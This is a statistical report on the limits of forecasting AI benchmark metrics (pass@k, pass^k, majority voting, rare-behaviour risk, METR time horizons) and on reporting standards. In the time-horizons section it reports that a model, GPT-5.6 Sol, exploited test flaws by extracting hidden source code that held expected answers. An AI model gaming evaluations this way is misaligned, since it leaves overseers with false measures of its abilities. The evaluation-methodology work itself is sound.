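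There seems to be no published test of pass@k forecasts on the agent benchmarks of 2026. The closest test is in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), which forecasts an agent's later score on a task from its scores after two and four hours and from priors fitted to other tasks in the same category. But this forecast concerns progress over time, not repeated independent attempts, and the derivation of its curve assumes that every task is solvable.

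The number of runs needed is an obstacle to this kind of test. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of software security tasks, gives each agent four attempts of up to one hour at each of 250 tasks. Making 10,000 attempts per task would take 2.5 million runs for a single agent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) records 20 attempts at each of the 507 business tasks that Milletarì and Kundu analysed. An evaluator could fit a model to four of the attempts at each task and test its forecast of pass@16 on the other 16. This would be a useful check, but it would provide little evidence about the model's accuracy at k = 1,000.

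With only four attempts per task, an evaluator can still run a small test by fitting the model to the first two attempts and forecasting how many of the tasks that failed both will succeed on the third or fourth. This tests the step from pass@2 to pass@4, because only tasks that failed the first two attempts can raise pass@4 above pass@2, and no attempt is used both to fit the model and to check it. If two models forecast 10 and 25 such successes and 24 of the tasks succeed, the evaluator has good reason to drop the first model before forecasting pass@10.

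## The same limits for other evaluation metrics

Pass@k at large k depends mostly on tasks where p is close to zero. Other metrics depend on different parts of the difficulty distribution, or on which tasks the benchmark contains. The same recorded attempts can therefore be enough to estimate one metric accurately but not another.

### Pass^k, the chance of succeeding every time

A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to succeed every time, because nobody will be there to pick the best of ten attempts. Pass^k measures this kind of reliability. It is the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks:

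pass^k = E[p^k].

Milletarì and Kundu credit the metric and its unbiased estimator to Yao and colleagues. The estimator is the share of groups of k recorded attempts that contain only successes. For a task with c successes in n attempts,

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose six of eight attempts succeed. Of the 70 possible groups of four attempts, 15 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.214. The estimate of pass@4 from the same record is 1, because only two attempts failed, so every group of four includes a success. Substituting 6/8 for p in p^4 gives a pass^4 estimate of 0.316. Because p^k is convex, this plug-in rule overstates the system's reliability on average.

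When k = n, the estimator gives 1 if every attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so eight successes in eight attempts give a pass^8 estimate of 1. But a task with p = 0.69 has a true pass^8 of about 0.05, and it would still succeed on all eight attempts about one time in twenty.

When k is larger than n, the counts generally don't determine pass^k, because p^k has a higher degree than any polynomial whose average they identify. Swapping successes and failures turns pass^k into R(k), so the earlier methods for computing a range still work. In the 100-task example, with 30 tasks solved in neither attempt, 20 in one and 50 in both, pass^10 lies between 0.12 and 0.47.

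| Assumption about the 100 tasks | Range for pass@10 | Range for pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72–0.97 | 0.12–0.47 |
| No task has p below 0.05 | 0.81–0.97 | 0.14–0.47 |
| No task has p above 0.95 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.12–0.32 |

Ruling out very hard tasks removes over a third of the uncertainty about pass@10 but hardly affects pass^10. Ruling out near-perfect reliability instead reduces the uncertainty about pass^10, with little effect on pass@10.

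An accurate forecast of pass@k therefore does little to help predict pass^k. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and the rest have p = 0.9. Then pass@10 is 0.70 and pass^10 is 0.24. If the solvable tasks instead have p = 0.99, pass^10 rises to 0.63 but pass@10 is still 0.70, so a held-out test of pass@10 could not distinguish the two benchmarks.

A forecast of pass^k needs a separate test on the tasks that the system has solved in every attempt so far. In the 100-task example, the evaluator could run the system a third time on the 50 tasks it solved both times. It would solve about 42 of them again if pass^10 is at the bottom of its range, and 47 or 48 if pass^10 is at the top.

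### Majority voting

Pass@k is useful only to somebody who can recognise a correct answer. Without a checker, a common alternative is to ask the system m times and take the most frequent answer. If a question has two possible answers and m is odd, the vote is correct when more than half of the attempts are. For a question with success probability p, the chance of this is

Σ C(m, j) p^j (1 − p)^(m − j), summed over j from (m + 1)/2 to m.

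This is a polynomial in p of degree m, which simplifies to 3p² − 2p³ for three votes. Singh and Singh's result for polynomials therefore applies, so m attempts per question are enough to identify the accuracy of an m-vote majority.

More votes help on some questions and hurt on others. With p = 0.6, a majority of three votes is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes about 98%. With p = 0.4, those figures are 35% and 2%. As m grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions with p above 0.5, plus half of any share with p exactly 0.5. The benefit of many votes therefore depends on F near p = 0.5.

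Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, calculates what two attempts per question reveal about larger votes. Write μ for the average of p and ν for the average of p², which is the share of questions answered correctly twice. Averaged over questions, three-vote accuracy is 3ν minus twice the third moment, which two attempts do not identify. Its possible values put three-vote accuracy between

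ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ.

If the 100 tasks were two-answer questions, with μ = 0.6 and ν = 0.5, this range would be 0.55 to 0.67, so taking three votes could be worse than asking once. The low end comes from the distribution with the highest pass@10, in which 53.3% of tasks have p = 0.25. A checker can find the rare correct answers on those tasks, but in a vote the wrong answer usually gets the majority. The high end comes from the distribution with the lowest pass@10, in which 28% of tasks are impossible.

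Liu also shows that three votes must improve accuracy, whatever F is, if pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The example has 20 pairs with exactly one correct answer and 30 with none, so it does not meet this condition.

The range is much wider for an unlimited number of votes, where Liu's formulas give 0.4 to 0.8 for the same 100 questions. Suppose 20% of the questions have p = 0, 40% have p = 1 and 40% have p very close to one half. Voting eventually gets the last group all right or all wrong, depending on whether its p is just above or just below one half, so accuracy ends up at 0.8 or 0.4. This limit can exaggerate the practical uncertainty, because at p = 0.501 it takes about a million votes to be right 98% of the time.

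Liu proves that, for any finite number of votes, each end of the range is attained by a distribution with at most three difficulty levels. These distributions can change with the number of votes, whereas for pass@k the same two distributions give the limits at every k above n.

Liu allows for sampling error by taking the lowest and highest accuracy over a 95% confidence region for μ and ν. Two tests on held-out questions used this method, with two calls on each of 6,144 examples. In one, Llama 3.1-8B judged whether two questions were duplicates, and in the other, Phi-4-mini judged whether a sentence answered a question. The method gave lower bounds of 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points on the gain from three votes. A third call on 1,024 of the examples in each test showed gains of 3.22 and 4.65 points. Both exceed the lower bounds, which are low because they allow for the least favourable F.

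Two calls per example can also show that voting would improve accuracy too little to justify the extra calls. When Qwen2.5-7B ran at a low temperature, its two answers disagreed on about 0.6% of examples. Three-vote accuracy can differ from single-call accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate. After allowing for sampling error, Liu puts the largest possible gain at 0.46 percentage points for three votes and 0.47 for five.

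These were all small models answering yes-or-no questions. With more than two possible answers, the most frequent answer can win with fewer than half the votes. Liu's lower limit still applies if only one answer is correct, but the upper limit does not.

### Rare behaviour across many queries

Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour by extrapolating from a small set of queries to a larger one, rather than from a few attempts at one query to many attempts at it. In their work, p is the chance that a response to a given query shows an unwanted behaviour. The few queries with the highest p often account for much of the risk.

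In most of their experiments on dangerous information, they did not estimate p by counting bad responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so they could calculate the probability of one specific harmful text directly. The forecast then works as follows:

1. Convert each query's p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores among the evaluation queries.
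3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest p among n queries.

Suppose the line puts one query in 100 above p = 0.001 and one in 1,000 above p = 0.01. Between these two points, −log p falls by a third. It falls by a third of its remaining value with each further factor of ten, so the line forecasts that one query in 10,000 will be above p = 0.046 and one in 100,000 above p = 0.13.

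The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores. The ten highest scores must also lie far enough into the tail for the approximation to hold.

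A small, separate group of dangerous queries would violate this assumption. Suppose one query in 100,000 has p = 0.5 and the rest are harmless. A test of 1,000 queries would miss the dangerous kind 99% of the time, and it could not then be detected from the ten highest scores. But a deployment that answers 100,000 queries once each would produce at least one bad response with probability 0.39.

Unlike forecasting pass@k beyond the number of samples per problem, this problem could be solved by testing enough queries, without any assumption about the tail. If queries are random draws, the chance of at least one bad response among n of them is 1 − (1 − E[p])^n, and one response per query is enough to estimate E[p]. The extrapolation is used because testing that many queries would be too expensive.

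Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on four Claude models from 2024 or earlier, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, normal distribution |
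|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad response, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50. The extreme-value method was clearly better, but its errors were still large. Its forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. This difference matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

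In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated p by sampling 100 or 500 responses to each query. The average error in the highest p was 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, picking the highest observed rates biases the estimates upward. If 1,000 queries all have p = 0.01 and each gets 100 responses, about 18 will show four or more bad responses, so the ten highest observed rates will all be at least four times too high. More queries would not remove this bias, but more responses per query would reduce it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise estimates each query's risk, then uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk of the worst unseen query.

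None of these tests covered a change in the kind of query. Attackers adapt their prompts to the model, and a larger sample of the old prompts would not include the new ones. The deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the evaluations, far below the scale of real use.

### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is how long humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

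In a note on the impact of modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains how it calculates the horizon. It makes about eight attempts at each of some 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to the fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

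The curve describes average success at each task length, so a 50% success rate does not mean every task has p = 0.5. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon alone does not show how much GPT-5 gains from a second attempt.

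One attempt per task is enough to identify an average success rate, so the main limitation is the small number of long tasks. Version 1.1 of the suite, which METR (2026) released in January, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The fitted curve is shallow, so a modest error in the success rate on long tasks greatly changes the estimated horizon. If the true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, the same slope would put the horizon at almost 24 hours. At 40%, it would be about 6 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

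The shape of the curve adds more uncertainty. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the fitted slope shallower, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR tested this by counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve the model's results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

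METR also tried other changes to the analysis of Claude Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min |

The drop with private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

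Task lengths are uncertain because they come from a few human attempts or from a researcher's estimate. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To correct for this, METR adds extra noise, measures the effect and extrapolates back to zero noise. The results are consistent with a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from zero to 60%.

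Using other plausible curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. But the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so this test cannot show which curve is right beyond that length.

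In May 2026, METR added its result for Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026) reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results give a lower limit for its horizon, but any upper limit comes from the assumed curve. Repeating those five tasks would not help much, because the missing evidence is about longer tasks.

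Scoring decisions can matter even more. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports time horizons from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts such attempts. METR does not consider any of these values reliable.

The trend over time is less sensitive to errors in task length than the individual horizons are. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time does not change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), re-analyses the data with uncertain human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account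 raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowered recent ones. ErnestScribbler warns that the doubling time itself could be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but had no data to test this.

Equal ratios of human time also do not always mean equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

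In November 2026, METR published a newer update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks address the shortage of long tasks that led to the 16-hour warning, but changing the kinds of task also changes what the horizon measures.

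OpenAI's figures for its own research work show how much the choice of tasks can matter. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That would put the 50% point at a few hours, well below METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although the two organisations use different systems and scoring methods. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

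## Reporting a result so that its assumptions can be seen

An evaluator who has made two attempts at each task can measure pass@2, bound pass@10 and forecast pass@100, and all three figures can appear in the same column of a table. Singh and Singh propose a reporting standard that separates measurements, bounds and forecasts.

| Kind of result | What it claims | What the evaluator should publish with it |
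|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate (k at most n) | The value of pass@k, apart from sampling error | The number of tasks, the attempts at each task, the interval method, and whether the interval is for these tasks or a wider population |
| Identified range (k above n) | Every value that the counts allow | The count distribution, any limits assumed for F, and whether the range treats the counts as exact. If it allows for sampling error, whether it covers the true value or the whole range |
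| Model-based forecast (k above n) | The value if the model is right | The form of the model, its treatment of tasks with no success, its error on held-back attempts, and the identified range |

All three also need a description of the tasks, the pipeline, and the rules for stopping and rerunning attempts. The most detailed recent official list of pipeline settings is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends recording the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompt templates, and the sampling and scoring settings. It also notes that the number of attempts affects pass@k. However, it does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no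 guidance on quoting a k larger than n.

The Network also advises evaluators to tune prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final evaluation. On a small benchmark, this can make the result much less precise. If an evaluator with 100 tasks reports on only 30 of them, the standard error of a pass@2 near 0.70 rises from 0.046 to 0.084. An evaluator who tunes and reports on all 100 tasks keeps the smaller standard error but may overstate performance, and should disclose the overlap.

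### Publishing the counts

The count distribution is the most useful thing to publish and one of the shortest. In the example of 100 tasks with two attempts each, it is three numbers: 30 tasks with no successes, 20 with one and 50 with two. From these, any reader can recalculate pass@1, pass@2, the range for pass@10 and the forecast of any model. Singh and Singh could calculate ranges for four datasets without running a model because Brown and colleagues had published the result of every attempt.

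A table of pass@1 to pass@n contains the same information if the values are exact, since they determine the first n moments of F, but rounding destroys much of it. With eight attempts per task, rounding each pass@k to three decimals can change the calculated share of tasks with exactly four successes by as much as 0.56.

Success counts for each named task are better still. They let readers find broken tasks, compare two systems task by task, and check whether one group of tasks accounts for most of the failures.

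### Guidance from NIST

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a statistical guide to AI benchmarks by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on all questions similar to those in the set).

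For the 100 tasks, pass@1 is 0.60 under either definition. The 95% interval is about 0.56 to 0.64 for benchmark accuracy and 0.51 to 0.69 for generalised accuracy, because only the second allows for a different draw of tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. If a report gives an interval without stating which accuracy it refers to, readers cannot judge whether a difference between models would carry over to new tasks.

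For pass@2, even the narrower interval cannot be calculated from two attempts per task, because the variance of the estimate on a fixed set of tasks is (R(2) − R(4))/N, and R(4) is not determined by those attempts. The counts in the example are consistent with a standard error from 0.014 to 0.036. The simplest solution is to use 0.046, the standard error for the wider population, and to say that it is conservative for the fixed set.

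Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider a generalised linear mixed model, which they tested on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A simple version gives each system an ability and each question a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the log-odds of success. The analyst usually assumes that the difficulties follow a normal distribution. According to NIST, a well-specified mixed model gives estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. NIST also recommends that evaluators disclose the assumptions of whatever statistical model they use.

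That disclosure matters more if somebody uses the fitted model to forecast pass@k. The data identify average accuracy whatever the shape of F, but for k above n the forecast depends partly on the assumed normal distribution. Fitted to the 100-task counts, the normal model gives a pass@10 of about 0.85, the same as the Beta model. This agreement is little reassurance, because both models assume that no task is impossible. Their forecasts also differ at larger k. After 10,000 attempts, the Beta model leaves about 0.8% of tasks unsolved and the normal model about 0.15%.

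Mixed models can also show how much of the variation in results comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. In one of NIST's examples, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about logical validity, but their answers to individual table questions were more consistent. A second attempt would therefore help less on the table questions. The gain from pass@1 to pass@2 is exactly E[p(1 − p)], the variance of a single attempt at a task, averaged over tasks. Benchmarks with the same accuracy can have quite different gains, so the gain is worth reporting alongside accuracy.

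In the same data, question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. An evaluator should therefore have better grounds than an "easy" label for assuming that no task has p below 0.05.

NIST has also drafted a broader guide to running benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), which includes a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The International Network built on that draft in its July guidance, which recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. Readers can't tell from any of these whether a value reported for k above n depends on an assumed shape for F.

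### Why a band around a fitted curve misleads

The commonest fault in reporting a forecast is to draw a 95% band around the fitted curve and present it as the full uncertainty. A typical bootstrap band for the 100-task example comes from these steps:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, with replacement, and keep each task's success count.
2. Fit a Beta distribution to the new counts and calculate pass@10.
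3. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Every repetition assumes a Beta distribution, so the band shows how much the forecast would vary with a different sample of tasks if that assumption were right. It does not include any error from the assumption itself. The next table uses a normal approximation to this band and keeps the shares of tasks with zero, one and two successes at 30%, 20% and 50%.

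| Number of tasks | Approximate 95% band for pass@10 | Range that the counts allow | Exact fits outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.72–0.97 | 28% of tasks impossible (0.72) |
| 1,000 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.72–0.97 | 20% or 28% impossible (0.79, 0.72) |
| 10,000 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.72–0.97 | 10%, 20% or 28% impossible (0.83, 0.79, 0.72) |

Adding tasks makes the band exclude more of the values that the counts allow, even though the extra data contain no evidence against those values. If 28% of tasks are impossible and the rest are equally hard, the nominal 95% interval from 1,000 tasks will almost never contain the true pass@10.

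The plot does not show this. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 0.046 at k = 2 and 0.051 at k = 10, so the band is nearly as narrow in the unmeasured part of the curve as in the measured part. A Bayesian credible band has the same problem if its prior allows only Beta distributions. Trying several models helps only if their assumptions about the hardest tasks differ.

A better plot shows the direct estimates, with their intervals, as points up to k = n. Beyond n, it shows the identified range as a shaded region and each forecast as a separate dashed line. An evaluator who adds a bootstrap band can label it "sampling error if the Beta model is correct".

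### Choosing how much to assume

Singh and Singh's work belongs to a field called partial identification, which owes much to the economist Charles Manski. Analysts face a trade-off he calls the "law of decreasing credibility", in which stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible conclusions. In the 100-task example, assuming nothing about F gives a pass@10 of 0.72 to 0.97. Assuming that at most 10% of tasks have p below 0.05 raises the lower end to 0.78, and assuming a Beta distribution gives the single value 0.85. If a report shows all three results, readers can use the one based on the strongest assumption they accept.

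A range is sometimes enough to make a decision, although a common objection is that decision-makers need one number. Suppose each extra task solved saves a company $100. Increasing the number of attempts from two to ten would solve between 2 and 27 more tasks out of 100, which is worth $200 to $2,700. Wherever the true value lies in that range, the company would gain money if the extra attempts cost $100 and lose money if they cost $3,000.

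If the extra attempts cost $500, whether they are worth buying depends on the true pass@10. The company could lose up to $300 or gain up to $2,200. Buying them is the better choice under the Beta forecast of 15 extra solved tasks, and also under minimax regret, a decision rule in Manski's work that requires no forecast. Under this rule, the company compares each option with the best decision in hindsight and picks the one whose largest possible loss is smallest. That loss is $300 if it buys the attempts and $2,200 if it does not.

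The objection is stronger when a decision-maker has good information that the counts do not contain, such as results from similar systems. A range that covers every conceivable F ignores that information and may give too much weight to implausible cases. It is then reasonable to use a model-based forecast as the main planning figure. Publishing the range next to it shows how much the decision depends on the outside information.

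### What recent evaluations disclose

NIST has observed that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. Recent studies of repeated attempts vary in how precisely they state this.

Milletarì and Kundu's fine-tuning comparison uses 20 attempts per task and reports pass@k only up to k = 20, so readers can use the figures without accepting a model of task difficulty.

Kazdan and colleagues give the formulas for their model, but they are inconsistent about the number of attempts, which makes their forecasts harder to judge. Forecasting pass@1,000 requires extrapolating tenfold from 100 attempts per task, but a thousandfold from one attempt.

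Singh and Singh disclose more about their own calculations. They used every task with at least 10,000 recorded attempts in the four datasets they chose, and show results under both treatments of tasks with no successes. They also ran each Beta-binomial fit from five starting points. The forecasts agreed to at least six decimal places, which rules out failed optimisation as the cause of their large errors. Singh and Singh plan to release the counts for each task, the random seeds and the code.

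METR's note on time horizons is also a good example, because it reports the results of other analyses alongside the standard estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Quoting only the 12-hour figure leaves out those results.

Ordinary accuracy figures also need this kind of context. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with possible harmful uses that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. The top-performing models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. If the questions were random draws with one attempt each, the 95% interval would be about ±4 percentage points. But experts selected the questions, so extending the result to other chemistry questions requires a further assumption. With only one attempt per question, the result would also be consistent with any pass@10 from 0.67 to nearly 1,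 which matters if a user can ask repeatedly.

### A model report for the 100 tasks

Suppose the 100 tasks are software bugs that an evaluator drew at random from 4,000 bug reports at one company. The evaluator tuned the prompt on other bugs, then made two attempts at each of the 100. The next table compares a weak report of the results with a sound one.

| Subject | Weak wording | Sound wording |
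|---|---|---|
| Main result | "The system achieves 85% pass@10." | "The system solved 70 of 100 tasks within two attempts. Pass@2 is 0.70, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.60 to 0.78." |
| Tasks | "Real-world software bugs." | "The tasks are a random sample of 4,000 bug reports from one company. The intervals apply to those 4,000 reports, not to bugs elsewhere." |
| Attempts | "Up to ten attempts per task." | "Every task received two independent attempts, each in a fresh environment. The evaluator reran three attempts after test-server faults, under a rule written beforehand." |
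| Counts | None | "Thirty tasks had no successes, 20 had one and 50 had two." |
| Pass@10 | "95% confidence interval: 75–95%." | "The evaluator did not measure pass@10. If the observed shares are exact, it lies between 0.72 and 0.97. After allowing for sampling error, it lies between 0.60 and 0.9996 with at least 95% confidence." |
| Forecast | "The model fits the data perfectly." | "A Beta-binomial model forecasts 0.85, or about 0.75 to 0.95 with sampling error if that model is right. A model with 28% impossible tasks fits equally well and forecasts 0.72. Neither has passed a test on held-back attempts." |
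| Unsolved tasks | "The other tasks need more attempts." | "Reference solutions pass the tests for all 30 unsolved tasks. It is unknown how many of them the system can solve." |

The full report would also list the pipeline settings that the International Network recommends. If there is room for only one sentence, the evaluator could write, "The system solved 70% of sampled tasks within two attempts, and the results are compatible with anything from 72% to 97% within ten attempts." This sentence leaves out sampling error, so the report should give the intervals for it nearby.

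### Where to spend the next attempts

The evaluator's next purchase should depend on which is larger, the sampling error or the range that the counts leave open.

Suppose the evaluator can run about 80 more attempts. Two attempts on each of 40 new tasks would lower the standard error of pass@2 from 0.046 to 0.039, but the range for pass@10 would stay at about 0.72 to 0.97.

The other option is to make third, fourth and fifth attempts at the unsolved tasks, stopping each task at its first success. If the Beta model is right, this takes 30 attempts in the first round, about 25 in the second and 22 in the third, or about 78 in total. It gives a direct estimate of pass@5. If the failure rates follow the Beta exactly, it also narrows the range for pass@10 to 0.84–0.86, and calculating that range doesn't require assuming a Beta. If most of the unsolved tasks are impossible, the three rounds would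 take about 86 attempts, and the results would show that the Beta forecast was too high.

After that, adding tasks would be more useful, because with 100 tasks the standard error of pass@5 is about 0.04, which is larger than the width of the new range.

### A checklist for reviewers

- **Target:** Does the report define the metric, the tasks and the wider population, if any?
- **Attempts:** Does it give n for every task, and is the quoted k larger than n?
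- **Pipeline:** Could somebody else run the same system with the same prompt, limits and scorer?
- **Stopping and reruns:** Did the evaluator set the rules before seeing the results?
- **Counts:** Can readers obtain the number of successes for each task, or at least the count distribution?
- **Unsolved tasks:** How many had no successes, did the evaluator check that they are solvable, and how does the analysis treat them?
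- **Intervals:** Does each interval cover sampling error alone, or also the range of values that the counts allow?
- **Forecasts:** Does the report name the model, give its held-out error in both pass@k and the failure rate, and show the identified range at the same k?
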